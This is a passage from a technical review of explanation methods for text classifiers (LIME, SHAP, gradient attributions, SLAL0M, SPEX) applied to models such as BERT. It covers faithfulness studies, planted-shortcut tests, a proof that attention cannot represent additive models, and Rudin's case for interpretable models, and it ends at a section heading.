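Overlap also doesn't show which list is better. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, tried to measure quality directly. They trained a shallow CNN with max-pooling and a linear output, an LSTM, and BERT on three tasks for which people had marked the important words: logical inference between two sentences (e-SNLI), sentiment in film reviews, and sentiment in tweets. BERT was the most accurate on all three, with a macro F1 of 0.86 on the film reviews, against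 0.77 for the CNN and 0.57 for the LSTM.

They compared LIME, a sampling version of SHAP, occlusion (which removes one word at a time) and three gradient methods, and scored them on five properties:

- Agreement with people: whether the top words match those that people marked.
- Confidence indication: how well the word scores predict the model's confidence.
- Faithfulness: how quickly performance falls as the top-scoring words are masked.
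- Rationale consistency: whether two trained copies of a model with similar internal activations also get similar explanations.
- Dataset consistency: the same comparison for two texts given to one model.

When Atanasova and colleagues averaged the five scores, a gradient method came first or second for each of the nine combinations of model and task. LIME came first for two of them, and occlusion did worst overall. LIME, SHAP and occlusion were better at indicating confidence, as one would expect, because they work by measuring changes in the output.

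The faithfulness scores are the most relevant here. To calculate them, Atanasova and colleagues masked words in steps of 10%, from 0% to 100%, starting with the words the explanation scored highest, and measured the area under the resulting performance curve. A lower score is better because it means performance fell sooner.

| Method | BERT: inference | BERT: film reviews | BERT: tweets | CNN: inference | CNN: film reviews | CNN: tweets |
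|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 | 31.6 | 49.2 | 35.9 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 | 47.1 | 62.1 | 64.5 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 | 56.2 | 59.1 | 65.8 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 | 54.3 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Random scores got 56.1 on inference, 49.3 on film reviews and 56.5 on tweets. No method clearly beat a random order for BERT on film reviews. This result is noisy, because the reviews averaged 835 words and the test set had only 199 of them, but the methods still did poorly on the task people most often use to demonstrate explanations. In DeYoung and colleagues' test on film reviews, LIME had clearly beaten random scores and done better than gradients, so the ranking of methods evidently depends on the details of the test.

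Atanasova and colleagues suggest that explanation methods may work less well on large, complex networks than on small ones like the CNN. The gradient methods fit this pattern, but LIME's faithfulness score was worse for the CNN than for BERT on inference and much worse on tweets.

The first two rows of the table differ only in how they combine the hundreds of numbers a gradient method produces for each word, one for each dimension of the word's vector. The mean adds them up and divides by the number of dimensions, so positive and negative values can cancel. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, so it is never negative. The mean did much worse than the L2 norm, although it is the more principled choice in a ReLU network with max-pooling, such as this CNN. If it starts from the class score, the mean version is, apart from the division, the exact attribution from the formula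 for the current region. The L2 norm's scores have no meaningful sum and can't show which class a word favours.

The exact attribution may still describe the CNN's calculation correctly, since an accurate attribution can also do badly in a deletion test. The L2 norm measures how sensitive the output is to a word in any direction, which may be a better guide to how much masking the word disrupts the prediction.

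Atanasova and colleagues also ran the methods on untrained models with random weights. On the inference task, LIME's agreement with people was 0.47 for the trained BERT and 0.26 for the untrained one, while random scores got 0.30. So LIME doesn't seem to favour the words people mark regardless of the model, which counts somewhat against the idea that its results are mostly bias. Gradients did worse on this check. With the L2 norm, they scored 0.50 for the trained LSTM and 0.41 for the untrained one, which is well above chance, so some of their agreement with people doesn't come from what the LSTM learned.

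### Planted shortcuts

Planted words allow a test that doesn't rely on masking. The full protocol in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* adds enough artificial examples to make a dataset 20% larger, and uses three kinds of rule to set their labels:

- Single word: one artificial word decides the label.
- Word in context: the word decides the label only if a second artificial word is also present.
- Ordered pair: two artificial words are present, and whichever comes first decides the label.

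The researchers planted these rules in two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and trained an LSTM and BERT on each. On test texts with planted words, these models were at least 99.7% accurate, compared with 50% for models trained without the rules.

A method's precision is the share of planted words among its top one or two words. These are the results for full-length film reviews from IMDB:

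| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

(For LIME, the table uses the version that replaces deleted words with the placeholder for unknown words. Integrated gradients starts from the mask marker for BERT and from the unknown-word placeholder for the LSTM, and works on log odds.)

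All four methods found the single word in the LSTM, and three of them found it in BERT. The results varied much more with two words. The plain gradient was the best method for BERT but among the worst for the LSTM, where a precision of about 0.5 suggests that it typically found only one of the two words. Testing it only on single words, or only on BERT, would not have revealed this weakness.

The settings mattered nearly as much as the method. When the researchers averaged the gradient instead of taking its L2 norm, precision for BERT on the single-word rule in IMDB reviews fell from 0.99 to about 0.4. LIME generally did better replacing words with the unknown-word placeholder than replacing them with BERT's mask marker or deleting them. The researchers suspect this is because fine-tuning adjusts BERT's response to the placeholder but not to the mask marker. LIME also needed about 1,000 samples,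 and increasing the number to 3,000 helped little.

The resulting recommendation to use the L2 gradient norm to find simple shortcuts in BERT is well supported. It doesn't extend to explaining why a review was positive, because the norm has no sign. The paper opens with a sentence in which the word "eastwood" got the highest score from the L2 norm and the lowest from LIME. These scores are compatible if the word counted strongly against the class. The results also come from a single training run of each model.

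In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model that generates text, to give one fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. They then measured how much of each method's attribution fell on the trigger. In the version that responded most reliably, the share was 1.00 for removing one word at a time, 0.67 for Shapley value sampling, 0.37 for LIME, 0.14 for Kernel SHAP and 0.04 for integrated gradients. The order was the same in a version that responded less reliably, but no method exceeded 0.08.

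Removing single words was the weakest approach in Atanasova and colleagues' study but scored perfectly here, because a single word decided the outcome. Lee and colleagues attribute the low scores of LIME and Kernel SHAP to fitting a linear model to a non-linear one. This can't fully explain Kernel SHAP's score, because with enough samples its regression gives the same Shapley values as the sampling method. The gap between 0.14 and 0.67 more likely comes from too few samples. The sampling method took about ten times as long to run as the others.

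### Larger models

If explanations get worse as models get more complex, a series of models that differ mainly in size should show it. Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, applied LIME to four sizes of DeBERTaV3, a successor to BERT, with 22 to 304 million parameters. The tasks were natural language inference on two datasets and multiple-choice questions that require common sense. They measured faithfulness by comprehensiveness, and plausibility by the overlap between LIME's top words and those that people had marked, using the same formula as the Jaccard similarity. These are the results for the smallest and the largest model on the two datasets with human markings:

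| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Overlap with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (e-SNLI), smallest | 0.920 | 0.726 | 0.282 |
| Inference (e-SNLI), largest | 0.932 | 0.778 | 0.256 |
| Common-sense questions, smallest | 0.331 | 0.304 | 0.233 |
| Common-sense questions, largest | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.230 |

Comprehensiveness was highest for the largest model on all three datasets, so LIME didn't get worse with size on this measure. But Heyen and colleagues explained only 100 texts per dataset. With standard errors of about 0.02, only the rise on the common-sense questions is clearly larger than the noise. Also, comprehensiveness is a drop in probability, so a model that starts out more confident can show a larger drop.

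The overlap between LIME's explanations and human ones stayed flat. Heyen and colleagues take this as a sign that LIME's explanations don't match the models' internal processes, reasoning that a better model should rely on better evidence. That inference is weak because a larger model may get more answers right by using words that people didn't mark, and a faithful explanation would then not move closer to the human one. On e-SNLI, accuracy also rose by only 1.2 points, which leaves little improvement for an explanation to reflect.

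The study argues more convincingly that the test itself accounts for some of the low scores. Scores were lower when the right answer was "neutral", meaning that neither sentence implies or contradicts the other. Deleting the key words from such a pair usually leaves it neutral, so even a perfect explanation would score badly. The largest of these models is also tiny by current standards, and the study gives no evidence about models with billions of parameters.

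### Rudin's case for not needing an explanation

Explaining BERT's predictions makes sense only if BERT is worth using. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers in fields such as criminal justice and medicine should use a model that people can understand in the first place.

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model completely could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. A surrogate that always agrees with the model can still be unfaithful to it. In Rudin's example, a surrogate attributes a defendant's predicted arrest to race, when the model uses only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

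Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. A three-rule model based on age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest in a Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors. Rudin expects such cases more generally because finite data usually allow many different models with nearly the best accuracy. If this collection of models, known as the Rashomon set, is large, it probably contains a simple one. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey that Rudin co-wrote, repeats that black boxes are generally no more accurate than well-designed interpretable models.

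For text, the accuracies that Lai and colleagues measured allow a rough check:

| Dataset | SVM | BERT | Gap in points | Share of the SVM's errors that BERT avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 92.3 | 95.5 | 3.2 | 42% |
| Film-review sentences | 80.8 | 92.2 | 11.4 | 59% |
| Hotel reviews | 86.3 | 90.9 | 4.6 | 34% |

The gap on the hotel reviews could be partly luck. The test set was a fifth of 1,200 reviews, so 4.6 points is about 11 reviews. The gap on the film-review sentences is large and consistent with BERT's lead of about ten points over a wide MLP on film reviews. These sentences average 20 words, so a single "not" can decide the label. A Yelp review averages 135 words and usually repeats its opinion in several ways, so a model that only adds up words can get one of them wrong and still predict the right label.

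The SVM is also not quite the kind of model Rudin means. It is additive, but it can have thousands of weights, and Rudin considers sparse models easier to understand because people can keep only a handful of things in mind at once. Lai and colleagues also trained an SVM with a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero. This sparser SVM was less accurate by 0.8 points on Yelp, 1.6 on the film-review sentences and 1.9 on the hotel reviews.

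These results don't refute Rudin, who limits the claim about accuracy mainly to structured data with naturally meaningful features, which raw sentences lack. A weak linear model also doesn't rule out a better interpretable one. Rudin describes a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, with data that included free-text repair tickets. Algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while understanding the results and reworking the data brought much larger gains. Nobody made such an effort for the SVMs here. But for short sentiment sentences, the burden of proof is now on anyone who says that an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

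An explanation of a single prediction can be exact, so Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong for such explanations. The phrase-by-phrase trace of a one-layer CNN and the region formula of an MLP are both exact for one text, but neither could replace the network, because the next text may need a different trace or formula. Rudin's claim does apply to LIME and SHAP when they describe BERT, since no short list of word scores reproduces BERT's behaviour, even on altered copies of one review.

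Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways the model might label other inputs, beyond those the prediction already rules out. They prove that gradients are not informative if we know only that the model is a differentiable function, because a function with a given prediction and gradient at one point can still do almost anything elsewhere. SHAP values are similarly uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Both become informative if the model is known to be simple enough, for instance a shallow tree or a function with low slope and curvature.

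These theorems support Rudin's suspicion that explanations work best where they are needed least. They also suggest a remedy, publishing a guarantee about the model's stability with each explanation. It is unclear how far the theorems apply to BERT, because they concern tabular data and a fine-tuned BERT is not an arbitrary function, although nobody has a useful description of the class of functions it belongs to.

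Other papers defend post-hoc explanations by what they are used for. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that scientists routinely learn from simplified models, and that an approximate explanation can be justified if it leads to hypotheses that researchers then test. This is reasonable for someone who uses a classifier to study how fake hotel reviews differ from real ones. It doesn't help someone whose genuine review a website has deleted as fake, because that person needs the reason for that one decision. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a 2021 survey, points to legal proceedings, in which someone may have to explain a model that is already in use and it is too late to advise building a different one.

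Simple models also may not be easier for people to understand. Bell and colleagues ran experiments in two areas of public policy and found that people did not necessarily consider interpretable models more explainable than black boxes (*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, 2021). The researchers still recommend interpretable models where mistakes have very serious consequences.

Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes uses. The stricter one would forbid a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Under that rule, BERT would be allowed for the film-review sentences, and probably for Yelp too. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would be easy for text classifiers, since a linear model takes little computation to train. A buyer would then know that BERT's advantage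 is 3 points on one kind of review and 11 on another, and could judge whether the extra accuracy is worth a model that is harder to explain.

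## Why one score per word misdescribes an attention model

LIME and SHAP explain a review with one number per word, and readers naturally add the numbers up. BERT's attention layers instead take weighted averages, which behave differently from sums as a text gets longer. If a customer writes "great great" instead of "great", a sum doubles but an average stays the same.

Leemann and colleagues used this difference to prove that a simplified transformer can't represent any nontrivial additive model. They then proposed a surrogate model that averages word scores instead of adding them.

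### The proof

The simplified transformer has one layer, one attention head and no position codes. The classifier reads its answer at one position r, so the output depends on only two vectors:

log odds = g(h_r, Σ_j a_rj v_j)

Here h_r is the vector of the token at position r, v_j is the value vector of token j, and a_rj is the attention weight that position r gives to token j. The function g stands for everything after the attention step. The proof then runs as follows:

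1. Take a text that consists of k copies of one word, such as "great". Without position codes, every copy has the same vector, so h_r is the same for every k.
2. All the keys are equal too, so every copy gets the same attention weight. The weights must sum to one, so each is 1/k.
3. All the value vectors equal the same vector v, so the attention output is k × (1/k) × v = v, whatever k is.
4. Both inputs to g are therefore independent of k, and so are the log odds.
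5. In an additive model, each further copy of "great" changes the log odds by the weight of "great". Unless that weight is zero, the two models disagree.

The argument also rules out additive models in which a word's weight depends on its position. The only exceptions are models with a constant output and models that depend only on the first token. Adding attention heads doesn't change this, because each head averages identical vectors.

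Adding layers doesn't change this either. The first layer outputs the same vector at every position, and that vector doesn't depend on k, so the same argument applies to the second layer and every later one. It also holds for GPT-style models, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, because averaging fewer identical vectors still gives the same vector.

*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) gives a related proof that covers more than repeated words. Without position codes or the GPT-style restriction, a transformer's output depends only on the proportions of the tokens, so it is the same for the strings "10" and "1100". Such a classifier would give a review the same score if someone pasted it in twice, whereas an additive model would double the sum of the word weights.

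### How far the proof reaches

The actual BERT has position codes, which could in principle reveal how long a text is. Leemann and colleagues reply that the layers after the attention step would have to undo the averaging for every possible text. The number of texts grows exponentially with length, far beyond what a network of BERT's size could store. This makes their claim plausible but does not prove it, because a network might learn a short general rule instead of storing every case.

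The proof also treats BERT's start marker as an ordinary token. Every input contains this marker exactly once, so BERT never receives a text made only of identical tokens. If attention is spread evenly over the marker and n words, the marker gets a weight of 1/(n + 1), which determines n. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) found that small trained transformers use the attention weight on an extra start token in this way, as a proxy for a count.

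In the simplified architecture, the marker is enough to restore the sum. Let the marker's value vector be (1, 0) and each word's be (0, w), where w is the word's weight. Their even average is

(1/(n + 1), Σw/(n + 1))

and dividing the second number by the first gives exactly the sum of the weights. A large enough feed-forward network can do this division for texts up to a fixed length. Leemann and colleagues' claim that transformers are "structurally incapable" of representing additive models is therefore too strong for a model with a marker. Training may still fail to find such a solution, which is a question for experiments.

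The marker's signal also fades as the text grows, because its share of the attention shrinks. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the first attention layer of Llama 2 does not distinguish a long run of copies from a single token at the start of the text. Averaging is only one possible reason that models lose count. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) examined five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and ruled out one attention-based explanation, that attention collapses onto a few of the copies, because attention was about equally spread out whether or not the models counted correctly.

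The proof's most important limit for explaining a single prediction is that it concerns all texts at once. LIME needs a linear model that fits only the altered copies of one text, and the proof doesn't show how good that fit will be. For example, a model that spreads its attention evenly takes an average, which at a fixed length is a sum divided by a constant. Such a model is therefore exactly additive as long as the investigator keeps the length fixed by replacing words with a placeholder instead of deleting them.

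How well one score per word describes a model has to be measured. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) applied Kernel SHAP on the e-SNLI inference task to a model trained to make sharp decisions. The median R² of the additive fit around single inputs was 0.028 for probabilities and 0.333 for log odds. These figures aren't directly comparable because they describe different targets, but on either scale, one score per word typically missed most of the variation.

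### Ten words with known weights

To see what transformers learn in practice, Leemann and colleagues generated data that followed an additive rule exactly. They gave each of ten words a weight: +1.5 for "perfect", +1.0 for "best", +0.6 for "good", −0.6 for "ok", −1.0 for "bad", −1.5 for "worst", and zero for "the", "we", "movie" and "watch". Each text was a random string of up to 30 of these words, 15 on average. The sum of a text's weights gave the log odds, and the researchers drew its label with the corresponding probability.

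They trained small ReLU networks, BERT, the smaller DistilBERT, and GPT-2 on such texts, then tested them on strings that contained only the word "perfect". The correct log odds are 1.5 times the number of copies. The ReLU networks followed this line with some error. The transformers gave almost constant outputs, and adding layers didn't change this. Even with their usual position codes, and the marker in the BERT models, the transformers had not learned to compensate for the averaging.

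A four-layer BERT shows the pattern on five short texts:

| Text | Sum of the true weights | BERT's log odds |
|---|---|---|
| "perfect" | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| "perfect perfect" | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| "worst" | −1.5 | −2.6 |
| "worst worst" | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| "worst perfect" | 0 | 0.0 |

No additive model can fit BERT's column, even with separate weights for each position. To match the first two rows, such a model must give "perfect" a score of 0 in second place. To match the third, it must give "worst" a score of −2.6 in first place. It would then score "worst perfect" at −2.6, but BERT gives it 0.0. The average of 2.5 and −2.6 is −0.05, which is close to BERT's score.

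The test with repeated words is severe. Strings of nothing but "perfect" hardly ever occur in the training data, so the transformers had to extrapolate, and ReLU networks easily extrapolate in a straight line. On more typical strings, an additive surrogate seems to do tolerably well. Leemann and colleagues fitted a linear model to BERT's outputs, and the mean squared error was 0.26 for a one-layer BERT and 0.45 for a twelve-layer BERT. By comparison, the true log odds in this dataset have a variance of about 5.6.

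They also used Kernel SHAP to explain the strings of repeated "perfect". Each copy should score 1.5 at any string length, and with a ReLU network it roughly did. For BERT and GPT-2, the scores were too high in short strings and too low in long ones, because SHAP divides a nearly constant output among more copies as the string grows. SHAP describes BERT accurately here, since each copy adds less in a longer string. But anyone who uses the scores to infer the rule behind the data will get it wrong. This matters most to researchers who explain a classifier to learn about the texts.

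### Two numbers per word

Leemann and colleagues call their surrogate SLALOM, for Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model. It gives each token a value v, which is the log odds of a text containing only that token, and an importance s, which determines how much the token counts when others are present:

log odds = Σ_i α_i v_i, with α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The weights α_i sum to one, as attention weights do. They depend only on the differences between importances, so the method fixes the sum of the importances. Suppose "great" has v = 2 and s = 1, and "the" has v = 0.5 and s = −2. In "great the", the weight of "great" is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻²) = 0.953, which leaves 0.047 for "the". The log odds are 0.953 × 2 + 0.047 × 0.5 = 1.93.

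| Text | SLALOM | Adding the values |
|---|---|---|
| "great" | 2 | 2 |
| "great great" | 2 | 4 |
| "great the" | 1.93 | 2.5 |

"The" has a positive value but slightly lowers the score here because it dilutes a stronger word. About 20 copies of "the" would match the weight of one "great" and lower the log odds to 1.25.

If a model has this form, a few queries can recover both numbers. The one-word texts give the values, 2 and 0.5. The two-word text gives the weight of "great", (1.93 − 0.5) / (2 − 0.5) = 0.953, and the logarithm of 0.953/0.047 is 3, the difference between the two importances. For a vocabulary of V tokens, this takes 2V − 1 queries. Leemann and colleagues also prove that a transformer can represent any SLALOM exactly.

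The minimal procedure is numerically unstable, so the numbers are fitted by regression instead. A fast version queries the classifier on random pairs of tokens from the review. A high-fidelity version, closer to LIME, queries it on copies of the review with up to five tokens removed.

The two numbers measure different things. On IMDB film reviews, BERT's values agreed with the weights of a simple word-count classifier better than its importances did, with a rank correlation of 0.62 against 0.35. On Yelp reviews, the importances were slightly better than the values at predicting which words people had marked as relevant.

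The values can also expose a weakness in the model. In a BERT model trained on film reviews, words such as "somehow", "anyway", "probably" and "surprised" had high importance and strongly negative values, though none of them is a criticism. Leemann and colleagues made four small edits to a favourable review, such as adding some of these words, and the prediction changed to negative even though the review meant essentially the same thing.

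However, SLALOM can represent only one kind of interaction, in which words compete for weight. Its output is a weighted average, so it lies between the lowest and highest word values in the text. If "not" and "bad" each have a negative value, SLALOM must score "not bad" as negative. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

### Better predictions, similar rankings

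To measure fidelity, Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from a review and used each explanation to predict how the output would change. The high-fidelity version of SLALOM had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to transformers. LIME, SHAP and the other additive explanations had similar errors, which may be as low as one score per word allows.

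Some of this advantage may come from the choice of samples. SLALOM's samples lacked at most five tokens, which makes them similar to the inputs in the test, whereas LIME by default deletes about half the words. Fitting a linear model to SLALOM's samples would show how much the averaging formula alone contributes.

The advantage nearly disappears when only the order of the words matters. In the insertion test, the investigator starts without the review's words and adds them back, starting with the highest-ranked. The score is low if the prediction recovers quickly. For BERT on IMDB, LIME scored 0.024 and SLALOM 0.023. In the deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked words first, a higher score is better:

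| Explanation | BERT, IMDB | BERT, Yelp | GPT-2, IMDB | GPT-2, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.875 | 0.797 | 0.479 | 0.444 |
| SHAP | 0.881 | 0.859 | 0.859 | 0.849 |
| SLALOM, high-fidelity version | 0.901 | 0.667 | 0.844 | 0.753 |
| SLALOM, fast version | 0.885 | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.727 |

SHAP did well in all four columns, although its scores are additive. The high-fidelity version of SLALOM was the best method for BERT on IMDB and the worst on Yelp. An additive explanation can therefore rank words usefully even if its scores poorly predict the effect of deleting those words.

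Ranking words with SLALOM requires combining each word's value v and importance s into one score, and Leemann and colleagues use v × exp(s). They derive this product from the slope of the output as a word is gradually removed, but that slope is α_i × (v_i − F), where α_i is the word's softmax weight and F is the log odds of the whole text. Their derivation drops F as if it affected all words equally. In the text "great the", the slope is +0.07 for "great" and −0.07 for "the", while the product is positive for both. The product works best when the prediction is close to an even chance, because F is then close to zero.

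### What LIME measures in one attention layer

LIME still returns coefficients for an attention model, and Lopardo and colleagues worked out what they mean in a simple case. Their classifier has a single attention layer with several heads, followed by a linear output. It has position codes and reads its answer at the marker, as BERT does, but it has no feed-forward network after the attention step. With one head, the score is

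f = Σ_t α_t c_t

where α_t is the attention that the marker gives to token t, and c_t is the token's value vector multiplied by the output weights. In other words, c_t is what the token contributes to the score per unit of attention.

LIME here replaces deleted words with the placeholder for unknown words. For a long text in which every word is different, Lopardo and colleagues show that the coefficient of the word at position t is approximately

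β_t ≈ (3/2) × (α_t c_t − α_u,t c_u,t)

where α_u,t and c_u,t are the attention and contribution of the placeholder at that position. With several heads, the formula averages this difference over the heads. A coefficient thus compares the word with whatever LIME puts in its place.

Suppose "slow" gets an attention weight of 0.05 and contributes −0.6 per unit of attention, so it adds −0.03 to the score. LIME's coefficient for "slow" depends on the placeholder that replaces it. If the placeholder contributes nothing, the coefficient is negative. If the placeholder gets the same attention and also contributes −0.6 per unit, the coefficient is zero and "slow" appears not to matter. If the placeholder contributes −0.8 per unit instead, the coefficient is positive and "slow" appears to support a favourable review. Lopardo and colleagues therefore call for choosing the replacement token carefully.

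The theorem assumes that the text fills only a small part of the model's 256-position window. The rest contains filler tokens, which also receive attention in this model. Replacing a few dozen words therefore barely changes the total by which the softmax divides, so the classifier is nearly additive over LIME's altered texts, which is why the result is compatible with Leemann and colleagues' proof. BERT normally gives no attention to filler, so replacing words would shift its attention weights more.

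The constant of 3/2 seems too large. Mardaoui and Garreau showed that LIME recovers the weights of a sum of word indicators exactly, which implies a constant of 1 for a nearly additive model. The proof appears to overlook that a word is more likely to remain in the text when LIME has deleted few words. The constant is the same for all words, so it doesn't affect the ranking of the words or the signs of their scores. Lopardo and colleagues report that the formula closely matched five runs of LIME on a film review of 99 tokens, even though some words occurred more than once.

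They use the formula to argue that LIME reveals more than the attention weights do. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show which class a word supports. They also don't account for the layers that follow. A word can receive a lot of attention and still have c_t = 0, in which case the output layer cancels its effect. Both LIME's coefficient and the main term in the gradient include c_t. In one of the paper's examples, every method gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient times input showed that it counted against the review. The attention weights ranked "popular" highest.

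This is a good argument against reading attention weights as explanations, at least for a one-layer model, where the formula shows exactly what the weights leave out. The evidence for deeper models is thin. Lopardo and colleagues trained a six-layer classifier and compared LIME's coefficients for one review with the average attention in the first layer. The correlation was −0.42, or 0.67 if the signs of the coefficients were ignored. They conclude that the two are related and that LIME adapts better to the model, but one review is not enough to establish either claim.

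### Scores for combinations of words

Another way to go beyond one score per word is to score combinations as well. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give positive attributions to both "never" and "fails", which hides the double negative. Some invented log odds show how this happens:

| Words present besides "Her acting … to impress" | Log odds |
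|---|---|
| neither | +1 |
| "never" | −1 |
| "fails" | −1 |
| "never fails" | +2 |

Each word lowers the score by 2 if added alone and raises it by 3 if the other word is already there. The Shapley value averages the two effects, so each word gets +0.5. SLALOM can't reproduce the table either, because adding a word always moves its output towards that word's value. To explain the second row, "never" would need a value below −1, but adding a word with that value couldn't raise the score from −1 to +2.

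SPEX describes the classifier's output with a Fourier transform, which has one coefficient F(T) for every set of words T:

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T)

S is the set of words present, and |S ∩ T| is the number of words in T that are present. In the example, the coefficient is −0.25 for each single word and 1.25 for the pair. The pair accounts for 93% of the variation in the four scores, so the best additive model explains only 7%.

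A text with n words has 2^n such coefficients, too many to estimate one by one. Earlier methods listed all the combinations up to a certain size and couldn't handle more than about 20 words. SPEX relies on nearly all the coefficients being close to zero. It masks words in planned patterns that merge the coefficients into groups, and most of the groups that matter contain only one large coefficient. Shifting the pattern either flips that coefficient's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which words are in the coefficient's set. The sequence of flips encodes the set in an error-correcting code, so SPEX can recover the set even from noisy measurements.

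Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to texts of up to about 1,000 words or sentences. One of their models was a DistilBERT that classified film reviews. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that score single words when parts of the text were randomly masked. Its drawback is that it needs about 20,000 queries for a text of 100 words, while LIME uses 5,000 by default.

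*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of queries by about a factor of ten. Important combinations of words usually contain smaller important ones. When a set of words had one of the largest Fourier coefficients, more than 80% of the sets formed by leaving out one of its words did too. Boosted trees are good at learning such nested patterns, so ProxySPEX masks random words, trains the trees to imitate the classifier's outputs, and calculates the coefficients from them. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy.

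Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with the lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero, on DistilBERT, using IMDB reviews of 256 to 512 words. As the number of queries grew, ProxySPEX's fit kept improving after the lasso's had stopped. This is more direct evidence against additive explanations than the proof about repeated words, because it comes from real reviews and a trained classifier. ProxySPEX was also better at finding words whose removal changed the output. ProxySPEX does less well when a combination matters but its parts don't, because its trees find combinations by starting from parts that matter on their own.

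Two papers take the idea further. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) reads the interaction scores directly from the trees, which avoids converting a large number of Fourier coefficients. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) instead extends existing attribution methods by measuring how much one word changes another word's score. In the example, "never" scores −2 without "fails" and +0.5 with it, so "fails" raises the score of "never" by 2.5. The approach also works with gradients and attention, and the effect of one word on another can differ from the effect in the other direction.

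Interaction scores are harder to read than a coloured sentence. Even 200 coefficients are too many for most users, and both SPEX papers say better ways to display them are needed. It is also unclear how well the combinations match human reasoning. Kang and colleagues found that SPEX's combinations overlapped with the sentences people had marked as necessary to answer a question. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that these markings were flat lists, which don't record how people combine the evidence.

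ProxySPEX's reported accuracy has the same limit as LIME's R². It applies to texts with about half the words hidden, so a surrogate can score well and still be wrong about the effect of removing a single "never" from the original text.

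## Deleted words, unnatural text and unstable explanations of BERT

LIME, SHAP and ProxySPEX explain a classifier by running it on texts with many words deleted. This is harmless for the linear bag-of-words model, because each word has the same weight in a fragment such as "slow bad" as in a full review. It is slightly less safe for an MLP on word counts, since deleting many words can produce word counts that are rare in real reviews.

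BERT's input includes word order, and developers fine-tune it on complete texts. LIME's altered copies look quite different; one in the ELI5 documentation begins "As my kidney , isn' any can". BERT still returns a probability for such a text, and the surrogate has to fit that probability, although nobody would submit the text for classification.

### How far fragments differ from real text

Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, use an imaginary classifier to show how deleting words can produce misleading explanations. The classifier judges the sentiment of every complete sentence correctly but gives the opposite answer if the verb is missing. For "The food was nice", a deletion method would give "was" a high score for "positive", because removing it flips the label. Yet the verb has no such role in the complete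 sentences the classifier receives in use.

They also measured how unusual fragments are for BERT. They removed either one random sentence or the same number of random words from each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and compared the vectors that BERT computes at its start marker. The original collection of vectors had to move by 8.6 on average to match the collection from passages missing scattered words, but by only 4.1 to match the collection from passages missing a sentence. This shows that BERT processes the fragments differently, but not that a classifier would mislabel them.

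In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) did check the labels. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT classifiers lost on film-review sentences (SST), logical inference (e-SNLI) and questions about a paragraph (MultiRC).

| Change to the text | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| One word replaced by BERT's suggestions | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
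| Many words deleted, as in LIME | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

Deleting one word does little harm, so the check suggested earlier, removing LIME's top words one at a time from the original text, is fairly safe. LIME's own samples, which are missing about half the words, do much more harm. The 16-point loss on SST may not all come from broken grammar, though, because a review that has lost "dull" and "boring" may no longer express an opinion.

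### Deleting, masking and replacing

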